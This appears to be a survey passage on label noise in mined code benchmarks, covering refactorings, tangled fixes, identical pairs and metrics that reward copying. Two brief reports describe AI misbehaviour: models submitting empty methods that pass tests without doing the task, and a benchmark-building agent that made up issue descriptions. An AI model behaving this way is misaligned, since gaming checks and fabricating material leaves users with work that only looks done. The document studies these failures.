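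PurityChecker, an extension of RefactoringMiner, tests whether method refactorings are pure, meaning that they change no behaviour. It lists the statements that the developer moved, modified or replaced, and checks whether fixed rules allow each change as part of the refactoring. Xu and colleagues report a precision of 95 percent and a recall of 88 percent. If the tool were used to clean a repair benchmark, its false positives would remove some real fixes, and the pure refactorings it missed would stay in the benchmark.

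None of these tools is designed to find deleted print statements, corrected messages or new version numbers. A syntax tree shows that a string changed, but not whether anyone relies on it. Miners have to find these edits with keyword patterns or by reading the items.

### How ManySStuBs4J handles refactorings

ManySStuBs4J is a dataset of small Java repairs whose makers tried to remove refactorings from the start. In *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?*, Karampatsis and Sutton (2019) searched 1,000 popular projects for commits whose messages contained any of ten words, including "fix", "issue" and "type". They read 100 of the selected commits and judged 94 to be bug fixes. They then extracted changes to single statements, ignoring comments, blank lines and formatting, and found 63,923 matches to 16 patterns of simple bugs, such as a wrong operator or two swapped arguments.

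To exclude refactorings, the program that built ManySStuBs4J looked for renamed variables, functions and classes in each commit and removed the renames along with all resulting changes in other files. *ManySStuBs4J Dataset*, the description that accompanies the data, also lists renamed function arguments and changes in the number of arguments among the exclusions. It describes this filtering only as an attempt to exclude refactorings.

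The difficulty is that the commonest pattern in the data looks like a rename. "Change Identifier Used", with 22,668 matches, covers statements in which one name replaces another:

```diff
-    int fee = deliveryFee(itemCount);
+    int fee = deliveryFee(orderTotal);
```

If both variables existed before the commit, the developer had passed the wrong one and the change is a repair. If `itemCount` no longer exists and `orderTotal` has replaced it, the change is a rename. The program can distinguish the two when the declaration is in the same commit. When an outside library renames a function and the project adapts its calls, the declaration is not in the commit, so the program could mistake the change for the pattern "Wrong Function Name".

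The "Change Modifier" pattern probably contains both repairs and trivial edits. It accounts for 5,011 matches in the dataset, and for 1,852 of the 10,231 in a smaller version. Modifiers are words such as `private` or `final` that control how code may use a variable or method. Adding `final` to a local variable prevents later assignments but usually changes nothing when the program runs, and RefactoringMiner counts added variable modifiers as refactorings. Other modifiers, such as `static`, can change behaviour.

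Later users have filtered the data further. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023) used the data to test whether models such as Codex would complete a piece of code with the original bug or with the fix. The researchers dropped every item with other edits nearby, because those edits might reveal the answer. This left 34,595 of the 63,923 items, and removing duplicates left 16,899.

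### The reverse problem in refactoring benchmarks

A benchmark that tests refactoring has to exclude functional changes, which a repair benchmark needs. Xu and colleagues explain that if the developers' answer combines a refactoring with a functional change, it is unclear which of the two the model should produce.

The study of energy use by Wang and colleagues shows how many functional changes can pass automatic checks. It took candidate commits from existing refactoring datasets and required both versions of the code to compile and pass the same tests, which had to execute changed lines. Two annotators then read the 543 commits that met these requirements and rejected 62 (11 percent), leaving 481, because those commits added functions, fixed bugs or altered the program's logic. The annotators initially disagreed on only 23 commits, which suggests that the distinction is fairly clear to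 people who read the code, but the work took about 120 person-hours.

To build SWE-Refactor, Xu and colleagues used RefactoringMiner and PurityChecker to select refactorings from 18 Java projects, then compiled the code and ran the tests, ending up with 1,099 items. They inspected 200 at random and found all of them pure. At PurityChecker's reported precision, one would expect about ten of the 200 to be impure, so either the later steps removed most of the errors or the tool works better on these projects.

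Some model outputs contained empty methods that compiled and passed the tests without doing the requested refactoring. When grading, the benchmark therefore uses RefactoringMiner a second time, to check that the model's answer contains that refactoring.

*SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) selected much larger refactorings in seven languages. It began with 29,782 commits whose messages contained "refactor" but not "bug fix", and kept 170. The researchers discarded commits whose software they could not build, commits that changed a single file or too few lines, and overly simple tasks, so the low retention rate does not measure how many candidates were impure. The keyword rule is a weak filter, since a message such as "Refactor login and fix crash" would pass it. For the final set, experts read each diff and rewrote the task description to match it.

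### Habits, and the value of trivial edits

Solving some trivial items doesn't require understanding what the program should do. If the reference answer deletes a forgotten print statement, a model trained on thousands of such deletions can match it exactly by repeating the pattern. Correcting a misspelt message requires only spelling, and raising a version number by one is often a good guess. Learned patterns like these can also interfere with repair. When Prenner and Robbes inserted logging statements into buggy code, a model trained on unfiltered data sometimes deleted the statement and left the bug.

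Arbitrary renames instead lower exact-match scores, since nobody could infer from the old Azureus code that its developer would choose the name `ConstantsV3`. We therefore cannot tell from the share of trivial items in a benchmark whether they raise or lower its scores.

One argument for keeping these edits in a benchmark is that developers spend a good deal of time renaming, restructuring and tidying code, and a useful coding assistant should be able to help. On this view, a benchmark without them would represent software development less realistically.

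The objection is a good reason to test these abilities, but not to count them as bug repair. They also require different instructions and grading. *CODETASTE* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 large refactorings and scores answers with the projects' tests and with rules that check whether the intended code patterns appeared or disappeared. The best agent reached 69.6 percent on the combined score when given a detailed description of the refactoring, but none reached 8 percent when told only which area to improve and left to work out what the developers had chosen. A model given a refactoring mislabelled as a repair is in an even worse position, because it is told to fix a bug and then graded against a restructuring that nobody requested.

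## Commits labelled as fixes that fix nothing, or only part

An edit can change a program's behaviour without being the repair described in its label. In the delivery example, suppose the developer adds a discount for new customers and writes "Fix discount issue" in the commit message. The commit adds a feature and fixes nothing. A tangled commit contains the fix along with unrelated changes, such as a new currency option. In a partial fix, the developer corrects the website but forgets the mobile app. Sometimes nobody has checked that the fault is gone, so the fix may well be correct, but there is no evidence that it is.

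These errors call for different remedies. Dataset builders can delete a commit that fixes nothing, but they have to split one that mixes a fix with other changes. Recognising a partial fix usually requires knowing what happened later, and checking a fix requires a test or a careful reader.

### Commits that fix nothing

A loose keyword rule lets in many commits unrelated to bugs. *ENCORE* (Lutellier, Pang and colleagues, 2019) collected pairs of buggy and fixed lines from 1,000 open-source projects to train a repair model, accepting any commit whose message contained "fix", "bug" or "patch". Of 100 random pairs the researchers read, only 62 came from real bug fixes, mainly because developers also use "fix" and "patch" for other work. Excluding messages that contained "rename", "clean up", "refactor", "merge", "misspelling" or "compiler warning" raised the share of correct pairs to 93 in 100.

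Filtering on six phrases is a simple remedy for such a large error. The improvement may be slightly overstated, though. If the researchers chose the phrases by studying errors in the same sample they used to measure the effect, the filter would do less well on new commits. With only 100 pairs in the sample, the true rate before the exclusions could also be anywhere from about 52 to 71 percent. At an error rate of 7 percent, about 80,000 of the 1,159,502 pairs in the final dataset would repair nothing.

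The Java dataset of Tufano and colleagues looks much cleaner. Two of the researchers independently judged 384 sampled commits, settled 13 disagreements, and counted 97 percent as real fixes. Their keyword rule is stricter and would exclude "Fix typo". But their test was also easier, since they checked whether the commit referred to bug-fixing activity, and a tangled commit passes that check no matter how little of it belongs to the fix.

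About 3 percent of the commits failed the check, and most of those were partial fixes, so the readers found hardly any commits unrelated to bugs. This is hard to reconcile with Herzig, Just and Zeller's finding that a third of the reports filed as bugs were something else. The results probably differ because Herzig and his colleagues applied written rules to the whole discussion of each report, while a reader who asks what a commit refers to will mostly accept the developer's description.

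Several of the ENCORE researchers later built CoCoNuT, another repair system. Prenner and Robbes report that the CoCoNuT team read 100 of its mined commits and found 7 unrelated to bugs. The other 93 match ENCORE's 93 in 100, and both figures may come from the same check, so it would be unwise to count them as independent.

The figure is also a poor guide to CoCoNuT's individual items. Each of its more than 20 million items is a hunk, an unbroken block of changed lines, and one commit can supply hundreds. Prenner and Robbes traced a sample of 800 Java hunks to 599 commits. The median commit touched 7 files and changed 366 lines, while the average was 29 files and 3,111 lines. They suspect that many hunks from such large commits are unrelated to any bug, and some contain no change at all.

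### Fixes tangled with other changes

*A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, by Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, measures how much of a genuine bug-fixing commit belongs to the fix. Dozens of researchers and programmers went line by line through 3,498 commits that fixed 2,328 bugs in 28 Java projects. Earlier work had already confirmed by hand that the commits addressed real bugs, so the results measure tangling (unrelated changes mixed in with the fix) and not wrong labels.

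Four people independently labelled each changed line in every commit as part of the bug fix, refactoring, a test, documentation, whitespace, or an improvement unrelated to the bug. A label counted only if at least three of them agreed.

The researchers estimate that between 17 and 32 percent of all changes in a bug-fixing commit belong to the fix. For production code, which excludes tests and examples, the estimate is 66 to 87 percent. (The body of their manuscript gives different ranges, 22 to 38 percent and 60 to 93 percent.) The figure for all changes is low mostly because tests make up 40 percent of the 289,904 changed lines, and a developer who fixes a bug should add a test.

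Production code matters more for a repair benchmark. In the median commit, 75 percent of the changed production lines belonged to the fix, but across all commits the share was only 49 percent, because some large commits consisted mostly of other changes. A miner that cuts commits into pieces takes more pieces from the large ones, so the lower figure is closer to what ends up in a dataset. Documentation and whitespace, which a script can strip out, made up 29 percent of the changed production lines. Of the remaining 102,620 lines, about 70 percent belonged to the fix, 10 percent did not, and the labellers could not agree on the other 20 percent.

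Careless mistakes can explain only a minority of the disputed lines. Herbold and colleagues estimated how often labellers made such mistakes from how often one labeller disagreed with the other three. Mistakes alone would have left at most 5,844 production lines without agreement, but 25,151 lacked it. Most of the disputes were about whether a change was part of the fix, a refactoring or an unrelated improvement. For example, if a developer stores the order total in a new variable and then corrects the comparison, one reader may see the variable as part of the fix and another as refactoring.

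Automatic tools do not reliably settle such disputes. The labelling software used an early version of RefactoringMiner, which flagged 23,682 lines as possible refactorings. For 21.6 percent of those lines, at least three labellers said the line was part of the bug fix. In some cases the tool had missed that moving code also changed what the program did. Deleting every flagged line would have removed real repairs.

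For research on program repair, Herbold and colleagues count only refactorings and unrelated improvements in production code as harmful tangling. By that definition, tangling affects 12 percent of the bugs if all disputed lines are treated as part of the fix, and 35 percent if none are. For research on locating bugs, a changed file is misleading only if no line in it belongs to the fix, which was true of 7 to 21 percent of the changed files.

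### Extracting the fix automatically

The makers of Defects4J untangled their commits by hand, which is accurate but slow. BugBuilder, a tool that Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Concise Bug-Fixing Patches from Human-Written Patches in Version Control Systems*, describe, does the job automatically when the project has tests. Suppose the developer of the online shop puts the order total into a new variable while correcting the comparison:

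```diff
-    if (basket.total() > 50) {
+    int orderTotal = basket.total();
+    if (orderTotal >= 50) {
```

BugBuilder would handle this commit as follows:

1. It runs RefactoringMiner, which reports that the developer extracted a variable.
2. It applies the same refactoring to the old code. The result is an intermediate version that has the new variable but still contains the wrong comparison, `>`.
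3. It compares the intermediate version with the fixed one. Two changes remain, the deletion of `>` and the insertion of `>=`.
4. It tries every combination of the remaining changes. Either change alone produces code that doesn't compile. With both, the program compiles, passes all the old tests and also passes the new test with an order of 50.
5. Since exactly one combination works, BugBuilder returns it as the fix.

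If several combinations of changes work, BugBuilder returns nothing. For example, if the same commit also deletes a forgotten print statement, the tests pass with or without the deletion, so BugBuilder can't determine which version is the fix. It can separate a fix from the eight types of refactoring it can reapply, but it returns nothing for most commits that mix a fix with other harmless changes.

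Jiang and colleagues tested BugBuilder on 809 of the original commits behind Defects4J. Of these, 379 (47 percent) contained changes that the makers of Defects4J had removed by hand. The fixes made up 63 percent of all changed lines, ranging from 47 percent in one project to 96 percent in another. BugBuilder returned a patch for only 324 commits (40 percent), and 308 of these patches were identical to the handmade ones. The researchers read the other 16 and concluded that BugBuilder had left a refactoring in the patch in 4 cases and that the handmade patch was incomplete in 12. By their count, 99 percent of BugBuilder's patches were correct.

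The 12 incomplete patches can also be read as complete fixes for smaller bugs. In one case, the developers of a text-encoding library corrected the same fault in several nearly identical methods, but the Defects4J patch covers only one of them. Defects4J creates its faulty program by putting a bug back into the fixed version, so the other methods are already correct. The resulting bug is smaller than the one users reported, but it can still be a valid test of repair. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Defects4J may have used a different definition of a complete patch.

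### Partial and unchecked fixes

Developers sometimes close an issue and find out later that the bug is still there. In *Towards a Benchmark Set for Program Repair Based on Partial Fixes*, Beyer, Grunske and colleagues (2021) looked for such failed fixes in the 1,500 most popular C projects on GitHub. They wanted to give these fixes to repair tools as clues, since even a failed fix indicates where the developer thought the fault was.

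One of their examples is `col`, a small Linux program that filters text. It wrongly printed a blank line when given empty input. A developer added a check that made the program stop if it had counted no lines. However, the counter included only lines that ended in a line break, so a single line of text without one now produced no output. A second commit corrected the check. A benchmark that used the first commit as a repair would have a reference answer that fixes one bug but introduces another.

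The researchers used two patterns to find these cases. In the first, a developer closes an issue after a commit, someone reopens it at least five minutes later, and another commit follows before the issue is closed for good. In the second, the project's automatic tests fail on one commit for an issue and pass on a later one. The patterns matched 2,380 issues, and 2,204 tasks remained after the researchers dropped those with missing program versions.

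This number does not measure how common partial fixes are. Beyer and colleagues had not yet validated the tasks, and tests can fail or issues reopen for reasons unrelated to the first fix. The search also missed many real cases because it required an explicit link between commit and issue and ignored merge requests. The patterns can still serve as a simple warning sign. A miner could set aside any fix whose issue someone later reopened, although this would also remove some good items.

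When developers repair a bug in two commits, an ordinary mined benchmark turns the first commit into an item with a wrong reference answer. Under exact match, a model that repairs the whole bug scores zero on that item. The second commit starts from half-repaired code and may be a good item. Models also write partial patches that pass the tests, but that is a weakness of the grading, not the label.

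Most text-only items are unchecked, because the dataset contains no evidence of a fix beyond the commit message, which records only what the developer meant to do. A closed issue is little better as evidence, since some are later reopened. Line-by-line labelling by Herbold and colleagues identified which lines contributed to a fix, but did not establish whether the program then worked. The error rate for unchecked items will remain unknown until someone tests them.

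### Vulnerability datasets

Researchers mine commits in much the same way to train models that detect vulnerabilities, which are faults an attacker can exploit. They take a commit that fixed a vulnerability and label the earlier versions of the functions it changed as vulnerable. If the commit didn't actually fix a vulnerability, or also made unrelated changes, they label harmless functions as vulnerable.

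Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, checked four such datasets of C and C++ functions. Two of them independently read 70 random functions labelled vulnerable from each dataset. They accepted a label if the changed lines were relevant to the reported vulnerability, without testing whether anyone could exploit it. They also recorded why each wrong label was wrong, which makes it possible to separate misidentified fixes from tangled ones:

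| Dataset | Where the labels come from | Correct | Fix or warning misidentified | Function changed for another reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet | Artificial examples | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Devign | Developers' commits, filtered by hand | 80% | 7% | 13% |
| Big-Vul | Public vulnerability reports | 54% | 21% | 24% |
| D2A | Warnings from an analysis tool | 29% | 71% | 0% |

The last column combines irrelevant edits, such as refactorings, with changes that developers made elsewhere to accommodate the fix. With 70 functions per dataset, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The raters counted unclear cases as correct, so the true figures may be lower.

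Hand filtering evidently helped Devign, but it was applied to whole commits, and most of the remaining errors are unrelated functions changed in the same commit as a genuine fix. D2A avoids this tangling by labelling a function vulnerable if a tool's warning about a specific place in its code disappears after a supposed fix. But most of the warnings were false alarms, and the search for fixes counted words such as "memory" as signs of a fix, though they also appear in messages about harmless changes.

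Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CLEANVUL*, began with an even noisier collection of 43,029 function changes from GitHub, which they had selected by keyword. In a random sample of 487, only 28.7 percent fixed a vulnerability. They also sorted 136 of the unrelated changes by type:

| Type of change | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 56 | 41.2% |
| Ordinary bug fixes and features | 52 | 38.2% |
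| Adjustments that support a fix | 20 | 14.7% |
| Refactoring | 7 | 5.1% |
| Documentation | 1 | 0.7% |

Tests are easy to remove by file name. Ordinary bug fixes are harder to remove because they do change the program's behaviour, but their descriptions are misleading. One commit was selected because its message contained the word "attack", but it changed the rules for besieging towns in a computer game.

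To clean the data, Li and colleagues removed tests by name and had a language model rate each remaining change from 0 to 4 on how clearly it fixed a vulnerability. Keeping only changes rated 3 or higher raised the share of correct labels to 90.6 percent and left 8,198 functions. If 28.7 percent of the original 43,029 changes were genuine, the cleaning also discarded roughly 40 percent of the real fixes, reducing them from about 12,300 to about 7,400.

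### Code review datasets

In code review, a colleague comments on a proposed change and its author revises the code. In benchmarks built from these exchanges, a model must write the comment or make the revision. Rosalia Tufano, Dabić and colleagues (2024), in *Code Review Automation*, inspected 2,291 answers from three systems on such benchmarks and found that about 25 percent of the items were data extraction errors. (Michele Tufano, who led the work on the Java repair dataset, is a different researcher.)

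Two people judged each item. A revision task was valid only if the new code did what the reviewer had asked, just as a bug fix must fix the bug. In some items, the reviewer's comment referred to a part of the program missing from the benchmark, so even a human could not have worked out what to change.

The 25 percent figure comes from a sample that deliberately included similar numbers of valid successes and failures. The systems failed far more often than they succeeded, so the figure does not estimate the noise in the full datasets. The noise also seems to be concentrated among the failures. For one system that revises code, the researchers inspected 197 successes and 317 failures, and found that all the successes were valid but only 176 of the failures were. If this holds in general, the full datasets contain more than 25 percent noise, and the noise lowers the systems' scores.

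### Why the estimates differ

The share of correct labels in these studies ranges from 29 to 97 percent. Much of the spread comes from what the researchers counted:

| Source | Unit | Counted as correct if | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tufano and colleagues | Commit | It refers to fixing a bug | 97% |
| Lutellier and colleagues | Pair of lines | It relates to a real bug fix | 62%, later 93% |
| Herbold and colleagues | Changed production line | It helps to correct the fault | 66–87% |
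| Jiang and colleagues | Changed line | The handmade patch contains it | 63% |
| Croft and colleagues | Function from a real project | It is relevant to the reported vulnerability | 29–80% |
| Li and colleagues | Changed function | The change fixes a vulnerability | 28.7% |

Larger units tend to look cleaner, because a commit counts as a fix if any part of it is one. The definition of a fix matters at least as much. Herbold and colleagues found harmful tangling in 7 to 21 percent of Java files for research on locating bugs in production files. When they applied the criteria of earlier studies to their own labels and also counted changes to test files, the share rose to between 39 and 48 percent. In another example, Croft and colleagues judged 54 percent of Big-Vul's vulnerable labels correct, while Li and colleagues cite an earlier audit that put the figure at 25 percent, a gap that sampling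 error is unlikely to explain.

Programming language could also affect accuracy, but these studies can't isolate its effect. Low accuracy occurs outside C and C++ too. The raw collection behind CleanVul is mostly Java, and only 28.7 percent of its sampled changes were correct. The repair data of Tufano and colleagues is much cleaner, though it is also mostly Java. Projects within one language differ widely, with a range of 47 to 96 percent among the Java projects in Defects4J.

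None of the studies directly measured how many of the method pairs in the Java repair dataset are repairs. If 97 percent of the commits are real fixes, and 7 to 21 percent of the changed pieces in a real fix contain no part of it, then roughly 77 to 90 percent of the pairs are repairs or parts of one. The 7 to 21 percent range comes from whole files in other projects. Methods are smaller than files, which makes the estimate too high, but Tufano and colleagues also excluded the largest commits, which has the opposite effect.

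### Benchmarks built by agents

Some researchers now leave the mining to AI agents, which can read a commit and set up the project to run it. *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) describes a system that builds a benchmark from a written specification at an average cost of $0.79 per item. Bouzenia and Pradel found that agents working separately disagreed about what a bug is. One accepted style changes and new features, while another required faulty behaviour exposed by a test. BenchMeUp therefore has a model write a single set of selection rules before the search begins. For a repair item, it also requires a fail-to-pass test that fails again once the fix is removed.

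The researchers requested 50 items for each of four tasks, including program repair, and obtained 198. Of these, 180 (91 percent) passed automatic checks of their source, uniqueness and execution. Codex, a general coding agent from OpenAI, delivered 200 items from the same specifications, and 10 passed.

Bouzenia and Pradel read 40 of BenchMeUp's items, ten per task, and judged 37 valid. The other three all came from the task of writing a test that reproduces a reported issue. In two, the agent had made up a description of the problem instead of using the original report, and in the third, the reference test exercised code unrelated to the issue. Some bug fixes still contained unrelated formatting changes, and some issues were really feature requests.

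All ten repair items they read were valid, but ten is a small sample. If a quarter of the repair items were invalid, a random draw of ten would still be all valid about 6 percent of the time.

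## Pairs whose input and answer are the same

Some mined items are identical pairs, meaning that the input and the reference answer are the same after the benchmark's normalisation. A model gets full marks on such a pair for returning its input. Almost every commit changes something, so the change is usually lost when the miner processes the commit.

### How a change disappears

The simplest cause is data cleaning. Michele Tufano and his colleagues stripped comments, annotations, indentation and irrelevant whitespace from their Java methods, according to *Generating Bug-Fixes Using Pretrained Transformers* (2021), which uses the same data. If a developer only rewrites a comment or adds an `@Override` annotation, the two versions of the method are the same after cleaning.

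Placeholders can have the same effect. Suppose the delivery method originally has a parameter with an unhelpful name:

```java
public int deliveryFee(int t) {
    if (t >= 50) {
        return 0;
    }
    return 5;
}
```

The developer renames `t` to `orderTotal` and changes nothing else. If the miner numbers the names in each version separately, the parameter is the first variable both times and becomes `VAR_1` both times. The old and the new method then have the same normalised form:

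```
public int METHOD_1 ( int VAR_1 ) { if ( VAR_1 >= INT_1 ) { return 0 ; } return INT_2 ; }
```

Whether a rename remains visible depends on how the identifiers are numbered. Tufano and colleagues numbered both versions together, so `orderTotal` becomes `VAR_2` and the rename remains as a trivial edit.

Separate numbering can also erase a real repair. For example, a developer who had passed the wrong variable might change `int fee = deliveryFee(itemCount);` to `int fee = deliveryFee(orderTotal);`. If the miner extracts only this line, both versions become `int VAR_1 = METHOD_1 ( VAR_2 ) ;`, and the item contains neither the bug nor the fix.

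Sometimes the edit lies outside the code that the miner extracts. If a threshold is stored in a constant at the top of the file, a developer can correct it without touching the method that uses it. A miner that pairs the old and new versions of every method in a changed file, without checking which methods changed, will then record two identical copies of that method. *SecVulEval* (2025), a benchmark for detecting vulnerabilities in C and C++, drops commits that change no function. Cutting long code to a fixed length can also hide an edit that comes after the cut.

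Finally, fields may be empty, and a script that compares two empty fields as text will treat them as equal. Mashhadi and Hemmati (2021), in *Applying CodeBERT for Automated Program Repair of Java Simple Bugs*, found that some ManySStuBs4J items lacked proper before and after code. These items involved changes to modifiers or to the exceptions a method declares. Leaving them out reduced the larger version of the dataset from 63,923 items to 58,198.

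### How many there are

Prenner and Robbes compared the deleted and added code in a random sample of 800 Java items from CoCoNuT, the collection of more than 20 million hunks. Apart from whitespace, the two were identical in 148 items (18.5 percent). Both fields were empty in 61 of these. In the other 87, about 11 percent of the sample, the commit apparently replaced code with itself. Changed indentation is a plausible explanation, because a diff shows a re-indented line as one deletion and one addition, but Prenner and Robbes did not trace the causes. Given the sample size, the true share of identical pairs among CoCoNuT's Java items is probably between 16 and 21 percent.

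Normalisation can produce a much higher share. Hata, Shihab and Neubig (2018), in *Learning to Generate Corrective Patches Using Neural Machine Translation*, collected pairs of single Java statements from five projects to train a repair system called Ratchet. Method arguments vary so much that they were hard for the network to generate, so the researchers replaced the contents of every argument list with the word `arg`. The wrong-variable repair above would become `int fee = deliveryFee(arg);` on both sides. A later step removed all pairs that were now identical:

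| Project | Pairs before filtering | Removed as identical | Left for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambari | 4,253 | 2,353 (55.3%) | 1,481 |
| Hadoop | 11,952 | 5,812 (48.6%) | 4,448 |
| Camel | 25,562 | 11,346 (44.4%) | 9,518 |
| Jetty | 21,278 | 7,755 (36.4%) | 10,033 |
| Wicket | 21,268 | 7,068 (33.2%) | 9,657 |

This step removed 34,334 pairs across the five projects, almost as many as the 35,137 that remained. Hata and colleagues give changes inside arguments and changes to whitespace as examples of what it removed. Changes inside arguments probably account for most of the removed pairs, since the researchers had already set their comparison tool to ignore whitespace.

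These percentages measure how much information one normalisation step destroyed. They are not error rates for a published benchmark, because the network never received the identical pairs. They also don't show how many commits were trivial, since correcting a wrong argument fixes a common kind of bug. The pairs include ordinary changes as well as bug fixes.

Code review data has the same problem. Rosalia Tufano, Pascarella and colleagues (2022), in *Using Pre-Trained Models to Boost Code Review Automation*, collected 382,955 items, each with a submitted method, a reviewer's comment and the revised method. They required the two methods to differ. But after they removed inline comments and extra spaces, among other things, the two methods in some items became identical and some reviewers' comments became empty. They discarded 33,005 items (8.6 percent) for these two reasons together, so the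 share of identical pairs alone is unknown.

### Finding and removing them

A miner can find identical pairs by comparing the two sides of each item, provided the comparison comes after the last cleaning step. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) describes the check used for the PrimeVul benchmark. It strips spaces, tabs and line breaks from each function, computes a hash (a short fingerprint of the text) for the versions before and after the commit, and discards the function as unchanged if the hashes match. This is quick and works well for C and C++, but in Python it would also discard repairs that only change indentation.

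In vulnerability datasets, the miner gives an unchanged function contradictory labels, marking the same code vulnerable before the commit and safe after it. *A Function-level Dataset of Vulnerable and Fixed Source Code* (2026), which covers JavaScript and TypeScript, relabels such functions as non-vulnerable if the commit did not change their meaning. Parts of the dataset accept only commits with a single vulnerable function, so the relabelling also changed which commits qualified. It removed 12 false positives and added 17 functions that this rule had excluded.

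An item can be invalid even when its input and answer differ. In 2024, Rosalia Tufano and colleagues audited code review datasets whose makers had already checked that the two sides differed, and found that about a quarter of the items they inspected were still faulty. They also recommend removing items that change only the formatting, because an ordinary code formatter can solve them and they inflate exact-match scores.

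### What copying earns under exact match

A copy baseline always returns its input unchanged. Under exact match, its score equals the share of identical pairs. If the CoCoNuT sample were a test set and the grader ignored whitespace, the copy baseline would score 18.5 percent. That is higher than CodeBERT's 16.4 percent on the short methods in CodeXGLUE, although the two datasets are not otherwise comparable. The copy baseline repairs nothing, so its whole score counts as inflation in the inflation formula.

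The copy baseline is therefore an easy check on a text-only benchmark, as an empty patch is on an executable one. Lu and colleagues ran it on the CodeXGLUE repair task under the name "Naive", and its exact match was 0.000 on both test sets. Allowing for rounding, at most two of the 5,835 short items and three of the 6,545 medium ones can have the same input and answer. This is expected, because Tufano and colleagues had removed every pair whose two sides were equal after normalisation.

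*Syntax Is Not Enough* (2025) nevertheless reports that about 5 to 8 percent of the medium pairs show "no meaningful difference" between the buggy and fixed versions. If these pairs were identical, the copy baseline would have scored 5 to 8 percent. Their text must therefore differ, so if the estimate is right, it refers to trivial edits.

When Ratchet returned its input unchanged, Hata and colleagues counted the output as no answer, in the same category as code that could not be parsed. This rule is fair only because they had already removed the identical pairs.

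### Why copying scores so well under BLEU

Even without any identical pairs, a copy baseline can do well if the metric measures similarity of text. Lu and colleagues reported the following results for code repair:

| Method | BLEU, short methods | Exact match, short | BLEU, medium methods | Exact match, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy baseline | 78.06 | 0.0% | 90.91 | 0.0% |
| LSTM | 76.76 | 10.0% | 72.08 | 2.5% |
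| Transformer | 77.21 | 14.7% | 89.25 | 3.7% |
| CodeBERT | 77.42 | 16.4% | 91.07 | 5.2% |

On short methods, returning the buggy code unchanged earned a higher BLEU score than any of the three trained networks, so ranking by BLEU would have put a system that never fixes a bug first. On medium methods, only CodeBERT beat the unchanged code, by 0.16 points. Lu and colleagues ranked the systems overall by exact match, which does not have this problem.

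The explanation is that a fix usually changes few tokens. BLEU takes all runs of one, two, three and four tokens in the answer, calculates what share of each length also occurs in the reference, and combines the four shares as a geometric mean. The buggy delivery method has 23 tokens, and only `>` is wrong. This one token spoils 1 of 23 single tokens, 2 of 22 pairs, 3 of 21 runs of three and 4 of 20 runs of four:

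BLEU = (22/23 × 20/22 × 18/21 × 16/20)^(1/4) = 0.879

The unrepaired method still bills a customer incorrectly, yet its BLEU score is 87.9 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. The correct repair `orderTotal > 49` differs from the reference in two tokens instead of one and scores only 83.2.

Longer code makes the effect stronger. With the same one-token error in a method of 90 tokens, copying scores about 97, which helps explain why the copy baseline did better on medium methods than on short ones. *Excision Score* (Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the edit stays the same size while the unchanged text around it grows, BLEU approaches its maximum even when the edit is completely wrong. The same is true of other common measures that compare only the answer and the reference.

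CodeBLEU, a variant of BLEU that also compares syntax trees and the flow of data between variables, doesn't solve the problem. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025), a survey, explains that a model is still likely to score high if it makes a small change to the submitted code that differs from the expected one. In one study it discusses, the median CodeBLEU was above 80 percent.

Copying scores much lower in tasks where the answer has to look different from the input. Lu and colleagues also tested translation between Java and C#, where returning the source program unchanged scored 18.54 BLEU in one direction and 18.69 in the other. CodeBERT scored 79.92 and 72.14. A BLEU score in the high seventies is therefore a strong result in translation, but it is lower than the score for copying in the repair of short methods.

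### Metrics that score only the edit

A metric can detect copying only if it takes the input into account. SARI, a metric developed for text simplification, compares the input, the model's output and the reference, and averages three scores for the runs of tokens that the model added, kept and deleted. *Directional Diffusion-Style Code Editing Pre-training* (2025) reports SARI alongside exact match, BLEU and CodeBLEU because SARI evaluates the edit itself. But a baseline that copies the input keeps almost everything it should keep, so it can still get nearly full marks for kept tokens, which is up to a third of the total score.

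Gruzinov and colleagues remove this remaining credit with their Excision Score. It deletes the tokens that the input, the answer and the reference share in the same order, then applies SARI to what is left. In the delivery example, this leaves only `>` in the input and the copied answer, and only `>=` in the reference, so copying scores zero.

The researchers tested whether the Excision Score is a better substitute for running tests by collecting 26,568 answers from nine language models to HumanEvalFix, a set of 984 small buggy programs in six languages. The Excision Score correlated with passing the tests at 0.64, compared with 0.57 for SARI and about 0.51 for BLEU. When they added a long random prefix to the input, the answer and the reference, BLEU's correlation fell to about 0.45, while the Excision Score was unaffected. On a second dataset, where the reference edits changed about 21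 percent of the code instead of 5 percent, the metrics did not differ significantly. The choice of metric therefore matters most when edits are small, as they are in most mined repair data.

A metric with a correlation of 0.64 is still far from reliable for judging individual answers. Scoring only the edit solves the problem of copying, but it penalises correct alternatives. The repair `orderTotal > 49`, for example, would get little credit because it inserts none of the reference's new tokens.

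The survey of code review automation mentions another approach, a metric that compares the model's edit distance with that of an implicit no-change baseline. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. If the model's output is 2 edits from the reference and the input is 8 edits from it, the model has covered three quarters of the distance and the baseline none. If the input and reference are identical, the starting distance is zero and the fraction is undefined, so the evaluator has to remove the pair first.

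Edit distance can also show whether a correct repair changes more than it should. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) compares repairs of bugs that the researchers planted, so they knew the smallest fix. In two examples, o4-mini changed fewer tokens but renamed some nearby variables, while GPT-4.1 rewrote whole statements. By CodeBLEU, the rewrites counted as the smaller edits because they preserved longer runs of the original text. The researchers therefore chose token edit distance as their main measure of edit size. It is useful only alongside a check of correctness, because returning the buggy code unchanged is the smallest possible edit.

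### Duplicates are a different error

Removing duplicates (separate items with the same content) does not remove pairs whose input and answer are the same. Duplicates can greatly raise the score of a model that has memorised its training data, but they do not help a copy baseline.

Prenner and Robbes removed exact duplicates from TSSB-3M, a collection of small Python changes, and only 964,202 of its 3,341,232 items remained. Its creators had tried to remove duplicates, but they treated two items as the same only if both the commit identifier and the repository name matched. Developers often copy a whole repository to work on it separately, and the copy contains the same commits under a different repository name. Comparing commit identifiers alone would have caught these duplicates.

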